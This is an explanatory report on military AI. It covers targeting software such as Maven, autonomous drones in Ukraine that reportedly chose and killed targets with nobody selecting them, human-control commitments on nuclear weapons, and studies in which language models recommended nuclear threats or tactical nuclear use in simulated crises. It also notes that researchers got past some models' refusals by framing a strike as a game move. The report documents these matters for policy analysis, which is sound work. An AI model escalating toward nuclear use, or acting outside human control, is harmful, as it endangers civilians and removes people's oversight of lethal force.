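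Supporters of these systems argue that software would catch mistakes that people make, and their best example is Minab. A program that compared old and new satellite images might have detected the school's walls, and a simple internet search might have found its name. Albergotti says AI would be unlikely to make this error. He compares the debate to the one about self-driving cars, whose rare crashes attract more attention than the many that human drivers cause.

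The argument is plausible, but the use of AI it concerns may not have happened. Former officials said that reviewers who noticed something odd would normally have asked for an automated comparison of images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a secondhand account in The Yeshiva World that gives no results from the changes.

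A hypothetical check shows how this could save time. Suppose 130 of 13,000 listed targets have become schools, clinics or homes, and software compares each entry with maps and recent images. It flags 90 percent of the outdated entries and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the valid ones.

| | Review everything | Review only what the software flags |
|---|---|---|
| Targets to review | 13,000 | About 761 |
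| Hours at 30 minutes each | 6,500 | About 380 |
| Outdated entries that reviewers see | 130 | 117 |

The reviewers would do about a seventeenth of the work and still see nine-tenths of the dangerous entries. They would miss 13 dangerous entries, so they might spend some of the time they saved checking a random sample of the rest. The same software could therefore support careful or careless oversight. It helps most when it is used to find reasons against a strike, but much of the targeting software in Gaza and Iran was used to find more targets.

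Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so the current version may do better. A less accurate program can still be useful if it searches images that no analyst would have had time to open, but on these figures an officer would have been wrong to assume that Maven was more reliable than a human analyst.

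With a 10 percent error rate, Lavender could have made target identification more or less reliable, depending on how often Israeli analysts were wrong when they worked by hand. The IDF says that its tools help analysts to gather and analyse intelligence "optimally", but its response gives no error rate for either method.

There is good evidence that Maven saves planners time, but very little evidence about how they use that time. A headquarters that saves two hours on each strike plan can use them to check whether there is a school next to the target, or to plan more strikes. RUSI's analyst concluded that Israel had favoured speed in Gaza. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that US forces had mostly exhausted their target list in Iran, so a shortage of targets was apparently limiting strikes more than a shortage of planning time. A force in that position could review each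 remaining target more slowly with little military disadvantage.

Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up the same error. He said militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so companies do not build them. He thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards. At Central Command, the team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one by July 2026, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

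## Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

In Gaza and Iran, software helped staff find and prepare targets, and people ordered the strikes. In Ukraine, both armies also put software on the weapon itself, in small exploding drones that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact. A few of these drones appear to have picked their own targets. The evidence comes from one manufacturer, wreckage, and officials of a country at war.

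### How control passes to the drone

The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. A pilot hunting a rocket truck finds it on the video, decides what it is and flies the drone into it. The pilot chooses the target and can turn the drone away until the last moment, as long as the video link holds.

The radio link between pilot and drone often fails. Russian jammers protect valuable equipment inside a zone of 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers. The link therefore fails just as the drone starts its final approach. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes do too. Operators told CSIS that most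 cheap FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through the last stretch to its target without an operator's signal. The pilot flies the drone until the target, a truck for example, is in view, confirms it and hands over control. The software then follows the truck with the drone's camera and corrects for wind and movement. The VGI-9, a widely used module, gives the pilot an enlarged picture for checking the target and can then guide the drone into vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. The pilot still chooses the specific target, but can no longer call off the attack if a jammer has cut the link.

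At the next level of autonomy, people set an area and the types of object to attack, and the drone searches for something that matches and strikes it. The Ukrainian company ZIR makes a module that can recognise tanks, artillery, infantry, minivans and civilian cars. CSIS reports that the module can also find and attack targets in a set zone without any communication. Nobody picks the individual target, so nobody has the chance to notice a mistake, such as a truck carrying drainpipes that the drone has identified as rockets.

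| | Who picks the target | Who flies the last stretch | If a jammer cuts the link near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloting by video | Pilot | Pilot | The attack usually fails |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot, before handing over | Software | The attack continues and nobody can cancel it |
| Search and selection | Software, within limits people set | Software | Nothing changes |

The last two rows can differ by only one setting. Some drones already mark possible targets on the pilot's screen. The pilot chooses the target if the drone waits for confirmation, but the software chooses it if the drone attacks as soon as its confidence score passes a threshold. Investigators cannot tell from the hardware in the wreckage which setting the drone used.

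### What jamming and a shortage of pilots reward

CSIS estimates that guidance software raises the success rate of strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would use about 1.3 drones per hit instead of almost seven. These estimates come from interviews, not controlled trials, and manufacturers benefit from high numbers. Still, a much smaller gain would justify adding a module the size of a bar of soap. Soldiers can also learn to use such a drone in between half an hour and a day.

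Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones it built that year. By the spring of 2026, automatic tracking and terminal guidance were increasingly common on both sides, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews.

As the range of terminal guidance grows, pilots also choose targets earlier and from farther away. Recognition software used to lock on to a target from about 300 metres. It now does so from an average of one kilometre in combat, and from two in good conditions. For a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour, that increases the time between lock and impact from 11 seconds to 36, and then to 72. In 72 seconds, a family car could pull up beside a targeted truck. Distance also makes targets harder to recognise. A programmer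 with Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that software becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels wide. Pilots may have the same difficulty, because they are looking through the same camera.

Terminal guidance already deals with jamming around the target, so that jamming gives armies little reason to go further. Long-range jamming does give them a reason to let drones choose their own targets, because it can cut the link before the pilot has seen any target. The shortage of pilots is probably a stronger reason. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, makes a priority of killing Ukrainian drone operators. According to the July 2026 CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy*, hitting one target with one FPV drone takes three to six people. Terminal guidance makes their work easier, but somebody still has to watch each drone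 until it locks on. If the drones choose their own targets, one crew can launch ten.

Armies can beat jamming without giving up human choice. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands, so a jammer has no radio signal to block and the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, and each drone still needs a pilot.

The main obstacle to letting drones choose their own targets is that they often choose badly. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot, even though there was plenty of footage of Russian tanks to train them on. After Ukraine's Spiderweb attack on Russian air bases, Russia repainted its aircraft and put tyres on them to confuse recognition software. Several people also worried that drones would attack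 their own side. An army with software this poor can have a pilot check the target, or send the drones only where it expects nobody but the enemy.

### Libya in 2020 and Bakhmut in 2024

The first widely reported claim of a drone choosing human targets came from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used weapons including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described these weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish whether any drone had attacked in that mode or whether one had killed anyone, and both questions remain unresolved.

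The Ukrainian claim is more specific. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist magazine about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew in what he called "Terminator mode" to an area held by Russian troops. They sent back no video, and nobody could control them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of the drone. Ukrainian pilots then flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

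UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* points out that these statements are the only evidence for the killings. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) also treats the test as unconfirmed and places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. A later commentary, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), is less careful and states as fact that the drones killed at least two combatants.

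Kokhanovskyy makes drones and benefits from the attention, but his account is modest in some ways. He claimed only a few hits from ten drones and said his company had not repeated the test, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. There was no video feed, which limits what anyone can now prove. Later flights could show bodies and a damaged truck, but not what the software had detected or how it had classified what it detected. If a medic or a soldier trying to surrender had been in that field, the drones would have had no evident way to avoid attacking them.

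If the account is true, it also shows how much outsiders can miss. CSIS and Euromaidan Press had both interviewed many people in the Ukrainian drone industry. Yet CSIS reported after the test that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", and Euromaidan Press reported almost two years after the test that fully autonomous weapons did not exist.

### Zaporizhzhia, the V2U and Russian practice

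On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three people. The New York Times reported in August that experimental AI had guided the drone, citing Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who had examined wreckage. In their account, operators sent the drone to the station and left it to pick out the final target using software trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

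Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why the investigators think these drones flew without a pilot. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage and said unencrypted data on one included pictures of the terrain and code listing the types of object to attack.

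These clues differ in strength. The missing antennas show that nobody was steering, but not that software chose a target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, which cost a few hundred dollars and are widely available from resellers. The German company Quantum Systems uses the same computer in the Vector surveillance drones it supplies to Ukraine, and says people make the final decisions. The code is the best evidence, because a drone that only had to reach a fixed point would not need a list of things to attack. But only the Ukrainian side has publicly described it. The New York Times photographed computers from two other drones, and its article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

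Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system, according to The Insider. On this account, the drone killed the three people because it could not fly around a building, not because its software mistook them for a target. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the building, or the people, and turned away. But the planners had already decided to blow up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, and the drone might have killed more people if it had reached the tanks.

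Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The operators did not select the victims, but they had selected a particular petrol station, and its propane tanks could not move. A lawyer could argue that those tanks were a "specific target group", which would make the drone only semi-autonomous under the US directive. That argument would be much harder to make for the Bakhmut drones, which reportedly attacked whatever they found in an area.

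There is less public evidence about Russia's V2U, a different drone. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that it could search for and select targets by itself, and CSIS calls it "fully autonomous". Neither description shows how often the V2U has attacked without a person choosing the target. According to The Insider, there were no reports before Zaporizhzhia of deaths from Russian tests of drones that choose their own targets.

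A person probably still chooses the target for most Russian drones with AI. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, told Euromaidan Press in the spring that Russian operators still choose the target and the drones then pursue it. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the same institute, reaches a similar judgement about both sides. Practice may have changed since then. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukrainian specialists had found wreckage with a camera, a computer and no antenna before the July attack. In August, Ukrainian intelligence also reported finding a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, though a missile could use it for navigation alone.

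Russia has said little about its military AI since 2022, apart from its UN papers, in which it leaves the form of human control to each state. Outsiders therefore have to infer Russian practice from drones that crash in Ukraine, and they can recover little from those that explode as intended.

### Ukraine's rule and its exceptions

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets "in the final stages of interception", according to UNITED24 Media. The same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for using autonomous weapons. Both can be true if the ministry has an internal rule but no published policy. The CSIS study adds that Ukrainian law and policy do not define "autonomous weapons system", and that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any drone.

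The missing definition makes the rule hard to apply. Terminal guidance takes over in the final stage because the pilot may have lost the link by then. If the pilot's choice of target when the drone is still a kilometre away counts as verification in the final stage, most drones with terminal guidance comply. If someone has to verify the target just before impact, a jammed drone cannot comply unless it breaks off the attack.

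Public statements about these drones are often just as unclear. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) describes drones that find, follow and destroy their targets, and reports that Ukrainian soldiers say people still decide whether to attack. A drone that finds a truck, waits for a pilot's approval and then chases the truck would fit both descriptions. The Straits Times' opinion article *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) claims that Ukrainian Hornet drones hit supply routes through Mariupol in June "all without human intervention", but does not explain whether people had chosen the targets before launch.

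Ukrainian officials have also taken different positions on autonomous weapons. In a 2025 submission to the UN, Ukraine listed the loss of human control and the emergence of weapons that operate without human intervention among the dangers of military AI. Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026 and had left the post by August, was far more enthusiastic. Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* reports that he called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and argued that only they could provide security. Some Ukrainian commanders thought such talk was out of touch with fighting in the trenches.

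Fedorov's aides said the technology mostly identified military equipment, not soldiers. This limit is useful because a tank is easier to recognise than a fighter and is nearly always a lawful target. But equipment usually has people in or near it, and ZIR's software is also trained to recognise infantry. The ministry has opened its library of more than five million annotated battlefield videos to companies from allied countries for training AI. The library includes footage of how people run or hide from approaching drones.

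According to Meduza, Fedorov also said in July that Ukraine was testing AI systems that select targets independently over Russian-held Crimea. This appears to conflict with the ministry's ban on fully autonomous operation, but the ministry may exempt tests, or a person may still verify each target before the strike. If the ministry exempts tests in combat, the ban does little to protect people in the area, since experimental drones carry the same explosives as approved ones.

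Manufacturers mostly say they want to keep a person involved, although ZIR told CSIS that it was aiming for full autonomy. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). This is stricter than the arrangement he described at Bakhmut, even though shooting down drones is usually less dangerous to civilians than attacking people on the ground.

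### Delta and the decisions made before launch

Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and coordinates them with Delta, a battlefield management system that began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. Delta combines drone video, satellite pictures, sound sensor data, reports that civilians send through chatbots, and intelligence from allies. Commanders see the results on one map on a phone or tablet. Delta also helps units avoid collisions and tell friendly drones from enemy ones.

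Suppose a surveillance drone films the rocket truck. Delta's video service uses AI to rank incoming streams by how much is happening in them, so video of moving vehicles ranks above video of an empty field. An analyst watching the top stream logs the truck as a launcher, and a marker appears on the map. A commander sees it and sends the nearest FPV crew. The pilot finds a truck where the map shows a launcher and attacks after seeing a few seconds of poor video.

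That pilot is in the loop, and the drone may have no AI at all, but the pilot has mostly confirmed a decision that others made earlier, when software moved one video up the list and an analyst labelled what it showed. If the label was wrong, removing terminal guidance from the drone would not have saved the driver. An inspector who examined only the weapon would find full human control and miss the likely source of the error.

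When CSIS conducted its interviews, people still did most of the classifying and logging in Delta. The software can also support careful oversight by letting a commander check a video against a sound sensor or an allied report before sending anyone. Delta's acoustic network reports aircraft and missiles within about 12 seconds and has a false-alarm rate of 1.6 percent. Such checks help only if the commander has time for them and the second source is independent of the first.

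In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS expects this kind of software to eventually make decisions across the whole targeting cycle, from detecting a target to choosing the weapon. Ukraine could then let software choose the target and direct the pilot to it, even with a simple, remotely piloted drone. Russia is building a rival system called Svod, and its drone units already use another, Glaz/Groza.

### Whether anyone has fielded full autonomy

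CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* seems to contradict itself. In its technical discussion, it says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy". Later, while urging the United States to start experimenting, it says that "Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The two statements use different standards, and "fielding" can mean anything from a test in combat to routine use.

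"Edge" here means on board the drone. In the first statement, CSIS means a drone that can take a goal and work out the rest, including its route, its target and how to strike. The US directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is much easier to meet, because it does not require the weapon to plan anything. The table applies these standards to the two best-described cases, assuming the accounts of them are accurate.

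| Standard | Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selects and engages targets without further intervention | Yes | Yes, unless the tanks count as a group that operators chose |
| Takes a goal and works out route, target and method | No, people programmed the mission before launch | No, people chose the station and programmed the flight |
| Is in routine use | No, one test | No, experimental |
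| Works with coordinating software that also needs no people | No sign of it | No sign of it |

The first statement is true by the second, third or fourth standard in the table. The second is true if "fully autonomous" means what the directive calls autonomous, and if "fielding" includes experiments in combat. More precisely, Russia and Ukraine have probably each tested drones that select their own targets in combat, but neither is known to use them routinely. AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) likewise reported in November that such weapons were not yet in widespread use, although analysts had noted Russian use in Ukraine.

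The choice of standard affects which weapons a ban would cover. A ban on "full autonomy" in the demanding sense would not cover the drones in the Bakhmut test, because people had programmed them before launch and the drones only attacked whatever they found, without making plans of their own.

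## Nuclear decisions and simulated crises

None of the published policies on autonomous weapons clearly requires a person to approve every drone strike. Governments have promised more about nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use these weapons.

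### What the promises cover

A decision to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack starts when satellites or radars detect what may be a missile launch. Officers judge whether the warning is real, staff prepare options, the leader decides, and crews check that the order is genuine before they fire. The term "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) covers the equipment and procedures used in these steps.

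On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the leader's decision, while France and Britain promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" should include warning and advice, but each government judges which actions are critical. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes both statements.

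The US Congress was more concerned with what happens after the president decides. Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the checks that an order is genuine, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the ..." on nuclear use. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes this as "meaningful human control", but the sentence it quotes from the law does not use that phrase. The wording is also soft, since it uses "should" and the section's title, as AGORA records it, begins "Sense of Congress", which usually marks an opinion rather than a command. The campaign group Encode, which helped to develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic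 communications, as long as people give the final authorization.

Suppose software reads satellite data and reports six incoming missiles with 97 percent confidence. A language model summarises this for the president and lists three possible responses. The president picks one, and crews carry out the order by hand. This would satisfy both the US–China understanding and the US law. But if the software has misread the data, the president may have no way to find out in time, which would make the president's oversight mostly formal.

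### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as a whole, including any part that uses AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly was concerned that AI could distort the information leaders receive and shorten the time they have to respond.

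The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia voted against it.

The association quotes a US objection to a companion resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The US delegation said that resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The association considers the US vote on the nuclear resolution consistent with this view, but that is an inference about the US motive.

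The nuclear resolution received 49 fewer votes than its companion resolution, and its wording may explain part of the gap. It covers warning and communications as well as the decision to launch, so it goes further than what most nuclear-armed states have promised. It also opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is awkward to endorse for a country that depends on them for its defence.

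| Commitment | What people must control | AI in warning and advice |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned |
| France and Britain | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Covered if the government considers it critical |
| US law for fiscal 2025 | The steps that carry out the president's decision | Allowed, according to Encode |
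| UN resolution, 2025 | All of NC3 | Covered, but the resolution is not binding |

The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda for its next session. RSIS regards this continuing discussion as the resolution's main achievement. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is less hopeful, citing rivalry between the major powers and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

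### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. After the September meeting, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

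The claim of a military agreement comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who spoke to the television channel CNBC the day after the Shenzhen talks. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

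These versions differ greatly in scope. If the agreement covers any military decision, it rules out a drone that chooses which truck to attack. If it covers only the start of a major operation, the US campaign against Iran would comply because a person ordered it, however little time officers spent on each of the 13,000 targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the two countries used in 2024, because an officer who is notified that a strike is under way is arguably involved in it without controlling it.

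Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in December that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Stan (2026) had already used that phrase in the headline of *‘Always under human control’*, an article about China's account of the September talks. The phrase applies to AI in general, so it could cover weapons, but it does not record a deal about them. Trump said only that the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails".

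The two accounts are therefore compatible, but the American one is more specific about military decisions and comes only from remarks by an official who does not run the armed forces. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). On the day of the talks, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews's *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

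China and the United States may still put a commitment in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they will draw up an action plan for their relationship, and their leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Until then, the 2024 understanding is the clearer commitment, because both sides affirmed the same sentence and it specifies the decision that people must control.

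### Language models in simulated crises

Most of these commitments leave room for AI advisers, so what such advisers would recommend matters. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and gave them to eight language models from American and Chinese developers. They varied the wording and the country making the decision, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

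The models recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of these answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, at 1.9 percent. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States.

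The models' answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, even though only the order of the options had changed. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce a different recommendation. Consistent answers were not necessarily cautious, however. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

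In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found far more escalation. He had three models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) in 95 percent of the games.

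| Share of each model's games | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the different storylines that came with them. To imitate technical failures and unauthorised acts, the game also sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a less extreme action and the game had escalated it. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

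### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because a game offers many chances to escalate. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. Repeated chances at that rate would therefore explain less than half of the 64 percent.

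The rules of Payne's game probably account for much of the rest. The side that escalates further gains territory, and a side with enough territory wins. The victory conditions do not include civilian deaths. Payne also gave one of the leaders a high tolerance for risk and, in some scenarios, told the attacker that "this opportunity may not come again". No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. A player who wants to win a game about territory has little reason to give any away, though Payne finds the result alarming.

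The language of a prompt can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a nuclear-armed country competing with a non-nuclear one for an invented resource. Only the language of the prompt varied. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues. Several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike, so the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal in one format is therefore weak evidence of what it will do in another.

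These results don't show whether the models are more aggressive than people. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players. A nuclear threat is also not always a mistake. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In the best human comparison, from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. Payne's summary is that the models were significantly more aggressive, but that game had no nuclear options. In another 2024 study, by Rivera and colleagues, most models escalated in conflicts between invented countries, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

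The models in the 2024 studies are now several generations old, and developers have replaced some of those tested in 2026. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its answers. The simulations therefore poorly predict what a particular AI adviser would recommend in a real crisis. They are better evidence that an armed force should test the exact system it plans to use, with many wordings of each prompt and repeated runs.

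They also leave out the person who receives the advice. In the robot experiment with US cadets, about half changed their answers after the assistant made its first recommendation. A president might be harder to sway than a cadet, or might rely more on advice because nobody has experienced the situation.

### Why governments have kept this decision

Several pressures that weaken human oversight elsewhere are weak in nuclear decisions. A targeting headquarters may have to check 1,000 recommendations a day, but a president may never have to decide on a nuclear launch. Removing the president from that decision would save no staff. A mistaken launch could kill millions and bring retaliation against the country that launched, so a government cannot accept errors in order to work faster.

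A state also usually gains little by cutting human review of nuclear decisions while its rival keeps it. If the state's missile submarines are hidden at sea, it can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so its leader can wait to learn whether the warning was real. In the rivalry game, it is therefore stable for both sides to keep human review.

This explains why governments promise that people will decide, but it does not prove that they keep the promise. Outsiders cannot inspect a country's nuclear command system, and one reason so many states have made the promise may be that it is easy to make.

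### When warning time is short

The argument about waiting is weaker for a state that fears losing its missiles or leaders in a first strike, because such a state may want to launch before the enemy's missiles land. The times below are invented and are in minutes.

| | 30-minute flight | 12-minute flight | 12-minute flight, faster software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and confirm the attack | 5 | 5 | 1 |
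| Reach the leader and advisers | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Send the order and launch | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Time left to decide | 15 | None | 3 |

Software could thus give a leader time to decide when there would otherwise be none. But the leader would depend more on the software's assessment that the attack is real, because officers would have only a minute to check it. Short warning times therefore put the most pressure on the steps before the decision, which the US–China understanding does not cover.

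A short warning time is a poor reason to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, because most alarms could be false even with a reliable warning system. If the chance of a real attack were one in 1,000 each year and the system gave one serious false alarm every ten years, about 99 percent of its alarms would be false. Making false alarms ten times rarer would reduce that share only to about 91 percent. Patriot crews in Iraq faced a milder form of this false-alarm problem.

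A person who understands this can contribute useful judgment even in three minutes. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no better sensor than the computer, but he correctly judged that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles, a consideration the computer's program did not include.

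Britain keeps all of its nuclear weapons on submarines and France most of its own, so neither has much need to launch on warning. They have also made the broadest national promise on human control, which covers "informing" a decision on nuclear use. States with more vulnerable nuclear forces have more reason to decide quickly.

Automation may also appeal to governments because it could make their nuclear threats more credible. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest this effect, which they attribute to people having less chance to back down. A government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders first might value that credibility. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, but does not specify whether officers or a machine would launch it.

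## Negotiations on international rules

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one since 2014 under the CCW, the UN convention on conventional weapons, where 128 countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting an "instrument", but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

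### From expert meetings to a draft

The convention's members set up the talks in 2013 and held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts then took over. In 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that people must stay responsible for decisions to use weapons.

In 2023 the members gave the group a more definite task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). Leaving this open allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one to work on the same text. The states met for 30 days over three years.

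On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report that every member accepted, including the United States, Russia and China. The outcome had been in doubt until the end. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought the group might not reach consensus because states still disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon and how to ensure human control.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

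The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do. An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), describes it as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if an operator has set the target's parameters. A drone that searches ten square kilometres for rocket trucks is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though a commander chose the type of target.

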